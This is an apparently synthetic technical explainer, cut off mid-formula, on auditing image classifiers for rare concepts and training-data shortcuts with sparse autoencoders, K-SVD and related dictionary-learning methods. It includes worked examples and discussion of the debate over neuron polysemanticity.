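# Auditing Image Classifiers for Rare Concepts with Sparse Autoencoders and Sparse Dictionary Learning

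## Rare concepts in an image classifier and what an audit looks for

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "airplane" or "pneumonia". It learns from images that people have labelled, and nobody specifies which visual properties it should rely on. An audit tries to find out which ones it uses. Properties that appear in very few images, such as a marking or a medical device, are much easier to miss than common ones, which almost any batch of images contains. Sparse autoencoders, and sparse dictionary learning more generally, are one way to look for these rare properties. They split the network's internal activity into many candidate concepts, often thousands, which a person can then review.

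### From image to label

A picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A vision transformer, a common modern design, first cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector (Fel, Wang and colleagues, *Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025). An *activation* is the vector that a network computes at one layer for an image or a patch. In most layers of interest, each entry in this vector is the output of one *neuron*.

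The last step is short enough to write out. If $h$ is the activation just before the output, the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a vector of weights belonging to the class and $b_c$ is a constant. The network converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

A *concept*, here, is a visual property that a person can recognise, such as an object part, a texture, a marking or a background. Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write this "linear representation hypothesis" as

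$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $\rho_j(x)$ is how much of that concept image $x$ contains. Put this into the formula for the score and concept $j$ contributes $\rho_j(x)\,(w_c \cdot d_j)$ to class $c$. A concept whose direction lines up with $w_c$ pushes the classifier toward that class; one at right angles to $w_c$ leaves the score alone. The final step can only take weighted sums, so anything that changes the label has to shift the activation along one of the directions that these sums pick out. That doesn't guarantee one tidy direction per concept, and Shi and colleagues note counterexamples, in some models, to the strong claim that every concept is linear.

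### One marking in 10,000 images

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten equally common classes, and 5 of its 50,000 training images, all of airplanes, have a small yellow square in one corner. The square is a *rare concept*, meaning one present in a small share of the images examined, here 1 in 10,000. If adding the square to other pictures raises the trained network's airplane probability, the square is also a *shortcut*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the classifier should use.

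Five images may sound like too few for this to happen. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tried nearly this case. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, and trained networks on the result. Then they added the same pattern to test images and counted the share for which

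$$f_c(x \text{ with pattern}) - f_c(x) > 0.1,$$

where $f_c$ is the predicted probability of the class in question. With their strongest pattern, random noise spread over the picture, this share rose significantly between zero and three marked training images, in all six combinations of dataset and class. Small, localised patterns generally scored lower, and the yellow square is of that kind, so "three images are enough" is the favourable case for a shortcut and shouldn't be read as a rule. The effect isn't confined to artificial patterns, though. On NICO++, a dataset of 55,838 photographs that have labels for both object and setting, Yang and colleagues let a setting such as autumn appear in training with only one class of object. Ten such images significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials.

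Average accuracy shows almost none of this. On CIFAR-10, one of the three standard datasets, accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the models, whether they were trained with no marked images or a thousand. Accuracy on test images with the pattern added did fall, and the extra drop began at around 10 to 100 marked training images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. The five images in the running example are just below that range, and may be enough to change the predicted probabilities but too few to change many labels.

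If 1 test image in 10,000 has the square and the classifier gets all of those wrong, average accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. The spread among the CIFAR-10 models was 170 times as large, so average accuracy would not reveal the problem. In practice, the classifier would probably get these images right, because images with the square from the same source as the training data will tend to be airplanes too. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that shortcuts often work on data like the training data but can fail badly after even a minor shift. Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on much larger groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes high overall accuracy alongside unacceptably low accuracy for particular subgroups.

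A purpose-built test can reveal the problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured patch on a varying share of the dog images in a training set, then put the same patch on test images of ships. Accuracy on the patched ships fell as the share of patched dogs rose. But an auditor needs to know about the patch to build that test, and the auditor here doesn't know about the yellow square.

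A *dictionary* is a set of directions, estimated from the activations themselves, that can be combined a few at a time to approximately rebuild each activation. Each direction is an *atom* (papers on sparse autoencoders also say "latent" or "feature"). The *code* for an activation is the list of weights, mostly zero, on the atoms, and the *active budget*, written $k$, is the number of weights that may be nonzero at once. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that computes the code in one pass and rebuilds the activation from it. *Sparse coding* finds each code by iterative optimisation instead, and the *amortisation gap* is how much worse the one-pass codes are.

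The dictionary has achieved *recovery* of the concept if one atom, or a small group of atoms together, is active on pictures with the yellow square and on few others. An auditor still has to find the right atoms among many. Fel and colleagues, for example, extracted 32,000 from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The *audit budget* is the amount of review an auditor can do, measured in atoms, images, labels or computation.

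### Four questions that are easy to run together

- Is the concept in the data?
- Does the network represent it?
- Does it affect the prediction?
- Does the dictionary expose it?

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. For example, an attribute can predict a label in the data without affecting the model's prediction. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation by the condition $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, which means that knowing the attribute $a$ changes the probability of the label $y$. The yellow square meets this condition by a wide margin, since the probability of "airplane" is 1 among marked training images and 0.1 overall. But a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that meet the condition, and the square may not be one of them. The result also depends on which images the auditor uses.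 An auditor who runs a random 10,000 images through the network, instead of the full training set, will have no marked images about 37% of the time, and no method of analysis can make up for their absence.

Similarly, a network can represent a concept without using it. The usual test of representation is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained with labels to detect one known concept from activations. A probe might detect the yellow square almost perfectly even if the square's direction is at right angles to every $w_c$ and so has no effect on the final scores. For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Evidence that a value can be read out of the activations ranks near the bottom, and evidence that intervening on the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway ranks higher. Adding the square to a picture and measuring the airplane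 probability, as Yang and colleagues did with their patterns, tests the effect on the prediction directly but doesn't show which internal direction carries it.

The dictionary only approximates the activations, which adds another source of error. It may have no atom for a concept that the network uses, or it may have one that the auditor misreads. Fel and colleagues found that, for each ImageNet class, one of the two dominant atoms typically fires everywhere except on the object, and only when the object is present. An auditor looking at a heat map of such an atom would naturally label it "background". An atom can fire in one part of an image because of something in another part, especially in a transformer, where information travels freely between patches.

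### Why not just read the neurons?

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for the faces of cats and foxes and for the fronts of cars. This is the standard objection to the simplest audit, which would skip the dictionary and examine neurons one at a time.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In a small example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first concept, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept appears independently in 1 of 10,000 images, that happens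 in 1 of 100 million. Sharing dimensions therefore causes the fewest errors for rare concepts, which unfortunately are the ones an audit looks for. A linear probe on $h$ can never explain more than half of the variance of either concept, however rare they are, so a low probe score doesn't show that a concept is missing.

If a network packs concepts in this way, the images that most activate a neuron may all show one concept and none of the other. The usual argument for learning a dictionary with more atoms than the layer has neurons is that it could give each concept its own direction. But polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than this argument suggests. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts whose directions are at right angles, and so do not overlap, still make every neuron polysemantic if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Nobody has measured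 how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from such rotations or other causes.

A much stronger challenge came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped establish the superposition account but now thinks it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped forms, and in a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, he counts more than a hundred such "pose" neurons in the model. The Hindustan Times reports that the cat-and-car neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In work on a language model that Shi and colleagues cite, the examples that most activated a random direction shared a coherent theme about as often as those for a real neuron, so a theme alone may prove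 little in an image model too. A theme is better evidence if it also predicts which images don't activate the neuron.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed readable. In a broader experiment, he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of cars where a larger version had several for specific cars, but he did not see neurons that combined unrelated things. He attributes most of the remaining apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops related offshoots during training. He also objects to dictionaries in principle, because training an SAE means studying a second model instead of the network.

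Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also thought the work's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. In the Hindustan Times, he worried that one may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee that one understands all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role, even a dangerous one, when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

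Later work supports Cammarata on the typical neuron, at least in language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one language model have either a single mode of operation or one whose effects dominate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Reading every neuron that matters may still be a lot of work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per word fragment as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

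For rare concepts, Nanda's worry seems more important. The yellow square could easily be a minor secondary trigger for a neuron that responds mainly to yellow road signs, and a reviewer who correctly described the main response would miss it. Tigges and colleagues themselves document a language-model neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raises the model's average loss by only 2.9%, but average loss, like average accuracy, can hide rare effects. An effect confined to 1 input in 10,000 would barely change it. So an auditor can accept most of what Cammarata claims about typical neurons and still need a way to find the exceptions. Whether a dictionary can find them depends on how well it recovers rare concepts, which researchers can measure without first settling how common superposition is.

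### Looking for the unknown and testing the known

An auditor who already knew about the yellow square could test for it more directly than with a dictionary, by adding the square to a few hundred test images and comparing the predictions, or by labeling some examples and training a probe. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) bases its argument on the difference between working with known concepts and discovering unknown ones. SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods at detecting or altering a concept named in advance. But an auditor can't use a probe to find out which concepts matter, because training one requires labels for a concept that somebody has already thought of.

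*Discover-then-Name* (2024) first trained an SAE without concept labels on the activations of CLIP, a model that links images with text, and only then matched the resulting atoms to words from a large vocabulary. The naming step might well give a yellow square in the corner a poor label, or a plausible but wrong one, so an auditor would also want to look at the images.

Unknown concepts and rare concepts pose separate difficulties, and the case for SAEs in *Position* mainly addresses unknown ones. The auditor may not know about a background that appears in a fifth of the images, but the dictionary has thousands of examples of it to learn from, compared with five of the yellow square. If the dictionary does learn an atom for the square and the auditor recognises it, the auditor can return to the less demanding tests for known concepts and check whether adding the square to a picture of a ship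 makes the classifier label the picture "airplane".

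## How a sparse dictionary is learned and searched

Every dictionary method starts with a large table of activations, one per image or patch. Here $x$ stands for one of these activations, as in most papers on dictionaries, and not for an image. $D$ is a matrix whose columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the atoms, and $z$ is the code. The aim is

$$x \approx Dz = \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with few nonzero } z_j.$$

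For $n$ activations, and with slightly different letters, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, state the problem as

$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - Dz_i\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d_j\|_2 = 1,\quad \|z_i\|_0 \le k.$$

The expression $\|z_i\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights in $z_i$, so $k$ is the maximum number of atoms used to rebuild each activation. The atoms have length 1 because otherwise one could double an atom and halve its weights without changing the reconstruction. The limit on nonzero weights matters more, because without it infinitely many dictionaries would rebuild the activations equally well.

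Finding the best code for a single activation is NP-hard even when the dictionary is already known, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. With 4,096 atoms and $k = 32$, there are about $10^{80}$ possible sets of atoms, so every practical method only approximates the best code. The sum also gives each activation the same weight, so an atom that helps with only 5 of 50,000 images reduces the total error very little, whichever method does the fitting.

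### Factorising the activations

Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, has no limit on $k$ and uses a rule about signs instead: every entry of $D$ and of the codes must be zero or positive. Put the activations side by side in a matrix $X$ and the codes in a matrix $Z$. The standard algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates two updates,

$$Z \leftarrow Z \odot \frac{D^\top X}{D^\top D Z}, \qquad D \leftarrow D \odot \frac{X Z^\top}{D Z Z^\top},$$

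where $\odot$ and the fractions work entry by entry. Each update multiplies by a ratio that can't be negative, so the signs stay right, and the total error never goes up. Because atoms can only add and never cancel, they tend to look like parts, and many weights end up at or near zero.

NMF has two drawbacks for an audit. First, it requires non-negative activations, which occur just after a ReLU but not in most layers of a transformer. Second, it produces sparsity only as a by-product. If there are as many atoms as neurons, $D$ can be the identity matrix, which reconstructs the activations perfectly, but then the atoms are just the original neurons. NMF is therefore most useful with fewer atoms than neurons, and a dictionary that small is unlikely to include an atom used for only five images.

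K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, enforces the active budget directly. It alternates between finding codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed choices of atoms. Valentin and colleagues find the codes by matching pursuit. This begins with the whole activation as the residual $r$, finds the atom $d_j$ most aligned with it, and subtracts that atom's share:

$$r \leftarrow r - (r \cdot d_j)\, d_j.$$

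It then repeats the search on what is left until the code has $k$ atoms. The second half of K-SVD goes through the atoms one by one:

1. Collect the activations whose codes use atom $j$.
2. Subtract from them what all the other atoms contribute.
3. Replace $d_j$ with the single direction that best fits the remainder (its first singular vector), and adjust the weights to match.

Only the activations that use an atom affect its update, so once an atom for the yellow square exists, thousands of ordinary airplanes that don't use it can't change it. Learning such an atom in the first place is harder. If all atoms were used equally, each would serve $nk/m$ activations, or about 10,000 for the 1.3 million ImageNet images that Valentin and colleagues used with $k = 32$ and 4,096 atoms. A concept present in 1 of 10,000 images would supply about 130.

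The original K-SVD is far too slow for tables of this size. The "double-batch" version, DB-KSVD, computes the overlaps between atoms in advance, so each step of matching pursuit needs only a lookup and an addition. It also updates many atoms in parallel and works on one batch of activations at a time. On 2.6 million activations from a language model, with 4,096 atoms and $k = 20$, Valentin and colleagues report that DB-KSVD took about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for the original. Their batches had 65,536 activations, so a concept in 1 of 10,000 activations would appear six or seven times per batch.

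### Solving for one code at a time

Another family of methods replaces the hard limit on $k$ with a price. For a fixed dictionary, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z \ge 0,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the weights and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer atoms active. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, starts at $z = 0$ and repeats

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z - \eta D^\top (Dz - x) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

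The term $D^\top(Dz - x)$ compares the current reconstruction with the activation and raises the weights of atoms that would reduce the error. Subtracting $\eta\lambda$ lowers every weight a little, and the ReLU sets any that fall below zero to exactly zero. The step size $\eta$ must be small enough for the iterations to converge. FISTA, the "fast" version, takes the same step from a point slightly beyond the latest code, in the direction of recent progress. This makes the guaranteed error after $t$ steps fall in proportion to $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$. To learn a dictionary, one alternates between computing these codes and updating $D$, as in K-SVD.

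### The encoder in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder doesn't iterate. In the basic version, as Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, write it,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms, so $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary $D$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together by gradient descent on $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, one batch at a time.

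An SAE encoder performs something like one step of ISTA, an iterative solver. Starting from $z = 0$, the first ISTA step gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda)$, which is a ReLU encoder with weights $\eta D^\top$ and bias $-\eta\lambda$. Training can find better weights for that step. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) extend the analogy to whole deep networks, which they interpret as optimisation algorithms written out layer by layer.

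*MonoLoss* (2026) dates the ReLU version to 2011, the TopK version to 2014, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU to 2024. SAE variants differ in how they use the scores $a = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$ to determine which atoms are active and how strongly. With a plain ReLU, every atom with a positive score is active, so the number of active atoms varies from one activation to the next and the penalty has to keep it small. The penalty also shrinks the weights of atoms that should be active. JumpReLU gives each atom its own learned threshold and passes the full score when it exceeds that threshold. A gated SAE computes two scores per atom, one to determine whether the atom is active and another to determine how strongly.

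A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active atoms at $k$, so a cluttered photograph gets no more atoms than a picture of empty sky, and a faint concept in the clutter may rank just below the cutoff and be set to zero. BatchTopK instead keeps the $Bk$ highest scores across a batch of $B$ activations, so $k$ is only an average and a cluttered photograph can use more than $k$ atoms.

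Matryoshka SAEs change the training more than the selection rule. They put the atoms in nested groups and train each group, from smallest to largest, to rebuild the activation as well as it can on its own. Valentin and colleagues adapted the idea to K-SVD with groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 atoms, fitting each group to what the earlier ones had left over. The first groups have to cover as much as possible with few atoms, so a rare concept would most likely land in the last one.

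The nesting is meant to help with concepts that occur together. On language-model activations, it improved DB-KSVD's result for "absorption", which Stanford AI Lab describes as a measure of how well a dictionary separates distinct but highly correlated concepts. The yellow square is an extreme case of correlation, since every training image with the square also shows an airplane.

A matching-pursuit SAE makes encoding iterative again. Its encoder selects the best-aligned atom, subtracts that atom's contribution, and selects again from the residual, until it has made $k$ selections. Each selection can therefore depend on the earlier ones, but encoding an activation takes $k$ sequential steps. Gradient descent still trains the dictionary.

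The selection rule probably affects which concepts an auditor sees, as well as how many atoms are active. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAEs are biased toward certain kinds of concepts, and report that a different encoder, SpaDE, finds concepts that other SAEs miss. Goodfire argues that some concepts fill a curved surface rather than a line, so its block-sparse featurizers use small groups of directions as the basic unit instead of single directions. In a synthetic test, these featurizers recovered such shapes with much higher fidelity than an SAE.

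### The amortisation gap

An SAE spends its effort once, in training, and then codes any new activation almost for free. What it gives up in exchange has a simple definition. Fix a dictionary $D$, and let $E(x)$ be the code from the one-pass encoder. The amortisation gap is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x - D\,E(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \min_{\|z\|_0 \le k,\ z \ge 0} \|x - Dz\|_2^2 \,\Big],$$

the average extra error from using the encoder's code instead of the best code with the same dictionary and the same budget. It is never negative, as long as the encoder respects the budget. Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large dictionary, so in practice a good solver stands in for it. That makes the measured gap a lower bound, because the true best code could be better still.

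A small example shows how the gap can hide a rare concept. Suppose activations have three dimensions and the dictionary has three atoms: "wing" $= (1, 0, 0)$, "tail" $= (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and "yellow square" $= (0, 0, 1)$. Wing and tail overlap, as related concepts often do. One picture shows a wing at strength 2 and the square at strength 1, with no tail in view, so its activation is

$$x = 2\,(1,0,0) + 1\,(0,0,1) = (2, 0, 1).$$

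A one-pass encoder can compare $x$ with each atom and keep the two with the highest scores. The scores are 2 for the wing, 1.6 for the tail and 1 for the square, so the code is $(2,\ 1.6,\ 0)$. The encoder keeps the tail instead of the square only because the tail overlaps with the wing. This code reconstructs the activation as $(3.28,\ 0.96,\ 0)$, with a squared error of 3.56.

Matching pursuit starts with the same scores and also picks the wing first, but then subtracts it, which leaves $(0, 0, 1)$. On this residual the tail scores 0 and the square scores 1, so it picks the square second. The code is $(2,\ 0,\ 1)$, the error is zero, and the gap for this activation is 3.56. Refitting the encoder's weights would remove 2.56 of that gap, but not the remaining 1, which comes from choosing the wrong atom.

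ISTA is slower. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, its first step gives $(0.9,\ 0.7,\ 0.4)$, with all three atoms active. The tail's weight reaches zero at the 21st step, and the code settles at $(1.8,\ 0,\ 0.8)$. The penalty lowers both true weights by 0.2, which is a tenth of the wing's weight but a fifth of the square's. It would have reduced the weight of a square with strength below 0.2 to zero.

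The dictionary in this example has a perfect atom for the square, but an auditor who relied on the one-pass codes would not find this picture among the images that activate that atom.

The encoder here reused the atoms as its weights, which is a little unfair because a trained SAE can learn other weights. With three independent atoms in three dimensions, the right weights would give the exact code every time. No weights can do this when there are more atoms than dimensions, which is the usual case. Wherever an atom is active, the encoder computes its coefficient as a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. To be correct for every pair of atoms, the encoder's row $w_j$ would need $w_j \cdot d_j = 1$ and $w_j \cdot d_l = 0$ for every other atom $l$. Such rows exist only if the atoms are linearly independent, which they can't be if they outnumber the dimensions. A trained encoder can still do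 well on combinations that are common in its training data, but five pictures with a yellow square would do little to train it on that combination.

The formula doesn't account for how the encoder's mistakes during training affect which atoms the SAE learns. Because of these mistakes, an SAE and a sparse coding method can end up with different dictionaries. Replacing the encoder with a better solver after training corrects the codes but can't add an atom that the SAE never learned. Experiments on synthetic data can separate errors in the codes from errors in the dictionary because the true atoms and codes are known.

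### Does K-SVD really beat SAEs on images?

The largest reported advantage for a classical method on images comes from Valentin, Sindhwan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding*. They applied Double-Batch K-SVD to CLIP's class tokens (vectors that each summarize a whole image) for photographs from the sbucaptions dataset. Double-Batch K-SVD recovered about 2/3 of the original signal, compared with about 1/6 for their SAE baseline.

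A sixth is suspiciously low. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a toolkit with more than 80 ready-made SAEs and related models, report that SAEs on CLIP can explain about as much variance as SAEs on language models do, although they need many more active atoms. Valentin and colleagues' later work on DB-KSVD, which shares three authors with the CLIP study, found nothing like a fourfold difference either. When they fitted both kinds of dictionary to DINOv2's class tokens for ImageNet, with 4,096 atoms and $k = 32$, the results were close for the larger model:

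| Measure | Model | SAE dictionary | DB-KSVD dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | DINOv2-S | 0.812 | 0.875 |
| Variance explained | DINOv2-B | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| Accuracy of a one-atom probe | DINOv2-S | 0.915 | 0.851 |
| Accuracy of a one-atom probe | DINOv2-B | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Fit of automatic names | DINOv2-S | 0.723 | 0.817 |
| Fit of automatic names | DINOv2-B | 0.797 | 0.802 |

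So the baseline in the CLIP study was probably badly tuned, and its figure of 1/6 of the signal isn't good evidence of a limit on SAEs. The comparison isn't exact, because the model and the images differ, and "signal" may not mean variance. If "signal" means one minus the relative error, 1/6 is roughly 31% of the variance, which is still poor.

The contrast might also arise because the DINOv2 experiment did not test the SAE's own encoder. Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both dictionaries, so that they could compare the dictionaries alone. A large amortisation gap in the CLIP study would therefore be compatible with near-equal dictionaries on DINOv2. But on language models the SAEs used their own encoders and were still competitive with DB-KSVD, so bad tuning seems the likelier explanation.

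The probe results are the most useful part of the table for an auditor. For each ImageNet class, Valentin and colleagues chose the one atom that differed most between that class and the rest, then measured how well it detected the class. The SAE did best every time, even though it reconstructed the activations less well. For someone who reads atoms one at a time, detection matters more than reconstruction, so variance explained alone is not a good basis for choosing a dictionary.

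Valentin and colleagues suggest that such similar results from two very different algorithms may mean that both are near the theoretical limit. That may be true on average, but both methods minimise nearly the same total error, so they could easily neglect the same rare concepts.

### From a layer to a ranked list

The auditor first chooses a layer. Late layers are the natural place to start because little computation separates them from the label. At the layer directly before the output, the formula for the class score also gives each atom's exact contribution. For example, Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to classify aircraft photographs and fitted an SAE to activations from its final feature stage.

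However, late layers seem to merge visual details into categories. Olson and colleagues fitted an SAE to each of DINOv2's 40 layers and found little activity among the atoms in the early layers. At layer 24, most atoms fired either for a single ImageNet class or for many dissimilar classes. Ninety atoms at layer 36 each matched a complete group of classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. A small yellow square might well be easier to isolate before this merging. An auditor with enough time would therefore examine at least two layers and accept a longer list to review.

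The next choice is between whole-image vectors and patches. A common vision transformer cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches. If the square fits in one patch, the marked share falls from 1 in 10,000 images to about 1 in 2 million patches. But the square may dominate that patch, whereas a class token must also represent the airplane, the sky and everything else in the image. Keeping only 40% of the patches to save computation would leave, on average, two of the five that contain the square.

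Fitting the dictionary requires choosing the number of atoms and how many can be active at once. Joseph and colleagues use 49,152 atoms for activations with 768 dimensions. Their penalty-trained SAEs for CLIP had roughly 500 or more atoms active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per word fragment in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They also trained TopK SAEs with $k$ at 64 and 128, and found that these still had atoms with several unrelated meanings. They suggest several explanations, including that images may be denser than text and that researchers have borrowed their training methods from language models. A value of $k$ that works for text may be much too small for patches, and weak concepts are the most at risk of being left out when $k$ is small.

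An auditor usually wants to look at images rather than millions of patches, so the patch codes for each image have to be pooled. Taking the mean can hide small markings. If the atom for a small square fires at strength 1 in one of 196 patches, its mean is about 0.005, while an atom that fires at only 0.05 in every patch scores ten times as high. Taking the maximum keeps the square's score at 1, but it also raises the score of any atom that fires by accident in a single patch.

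How to rank the atoms is even less settled. Ranking by frequency or total activity puts rare concepts at the bottom almost by definition, and so does ranking by average effect on a class. Suppose the square's atom adds 3 to the airplane score whenever it is active, but is active in only 5 of the 5,000 airplane images. Its average contribution is then 0.003. Averaging over only the images where the atom is active would give 3, but would also raise the rank of atoms that fired once by chance. Requiring activity in at least three or four images is a sensible compromise, though it excludes anything rarer.

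One can also rank atoms by how coherent they look. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a monosemanticity score, which averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the atom strongly:

$$\mathrm{MS}_j = \frac{\sum_{i<l} z_{ij}\,z_{lj}\,s_{il}}{\sum_{i<l} z_{ij}\,z_{lj}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the weight of atom $j$ in image $i$ and $s_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$ according to an image-embedding model. An atom for the yellow square might do well here for the wrong reason, since all five of its images show airplanes. If the square appeared on ships and dogs too, the same atom would be just as pure and would probably score worse.

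### Naming an atom and switching it off

The auditor now looks at the images with the highest pooled activation for each atom and tries to say what they share. Valentin and colleagues automated this step by giving the eight top images for an atom to GPT-4o-mini, which proposed a short description. They then took the 50 next-highest images and 50 random ones, used CLIP to measure how well the description matched each, and checked whether images that matched better also activated the atom more strongly.

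Many names were sensible, such as "Honeycomb structures" or "French horns". But a photograph of a cocker spaniel activated atoms named for chocolate Labradors and Scottish terriers, and one of velvet activated an atom named for mop heads. The names describe the top images but are evidently too narrow for the full range of images that activate the atoms.

This procedure has a more basic problem with rare concepts. Only five images contain the yellow square, so at least three of the top eight don't, and none of the 50 used to check the name do. A correct name would therefore get a poor score. Valentin and colleagues also averaged their scores over the 100 atoms with the highest variance, which are very unlikely to include an atom active in 1 of 10,000 images. The 0.80 in the table for DINOv2-B is therefore almost no evidence of how well rare atoms can be named. Someone looking for rare atoms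 should view the images in order and note where the shared property stops.

A name is still only a guess about what the network does, and the way to test it is to suppress the atom. The simplest edit subtracts the atom's contribution,

$$x' = x - z_j d_j,$$

and runs the rest of the network on $x'$. Replacing $x$ with a full reconstruction that omits the atom would be worse, because the prediction might then change just because the dictionary rebuilds activations imperfectly.

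In one example, researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP to tell 200 bird species apart, with 79.9% accuracy, and fitted a separate SAE with 24,576 atoms to patches from layer 11 of CLIP's 12. They selected the wing in a photograph that the classifier correctly labeled a blue jay. The most active atom there also fired on blue feathers in other photographs. When they reduced that atom, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" atom likewise changed a prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a dark necklace pattern changed one from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

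The new labels were specific and could have been predicted from the names, whereas random damage to the activation would be unlikely to produce the right near-relative each time. But the examples are hand-picked, with no count of the suppressions that did nothing or had strange effects. Feather colour is also a legitimate reason to call a bird a blue jay, rather than a shortcut. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to the problem of shortcuts. It suppresses a "blondeness" atom in CLIP to improve gender classification on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

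Suppressing the yellow square's atom could easily mislead the auditor. All the marked images show real airplanes, so the classifier will probably still label them "airplane" without the atom. The auditor should look at the change in the score instead of the label, and should also try the reverse edit, adding the atom's direction to the activations for pictures of ships. The concept may also survive suppression because it is spread over several atoms, which would make a shortcut look harmless. The auditor can check for this with a probe trained on the unedited activations, which should stop detecting the square once the concept is gone.

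### Browsing the list or querying it

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes between starting with an atom and working out its concept, which is what browsing does, and starting with a concept and finding its atoms. ESSI, short for Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification, does the latter for SDXL, a program that generates images from text. Baker first generates pictures from prompts that name the concept, and a segmentation model, SAM 3, marks where the concept appears in each. Every atom $j$ then gets the score

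$$\frac{\mu_j(c)}{\sum_i \mu_i(c)} - \frac{\mu_j(\neg c)}{\sum_i \mu_i(\neg c)},$$

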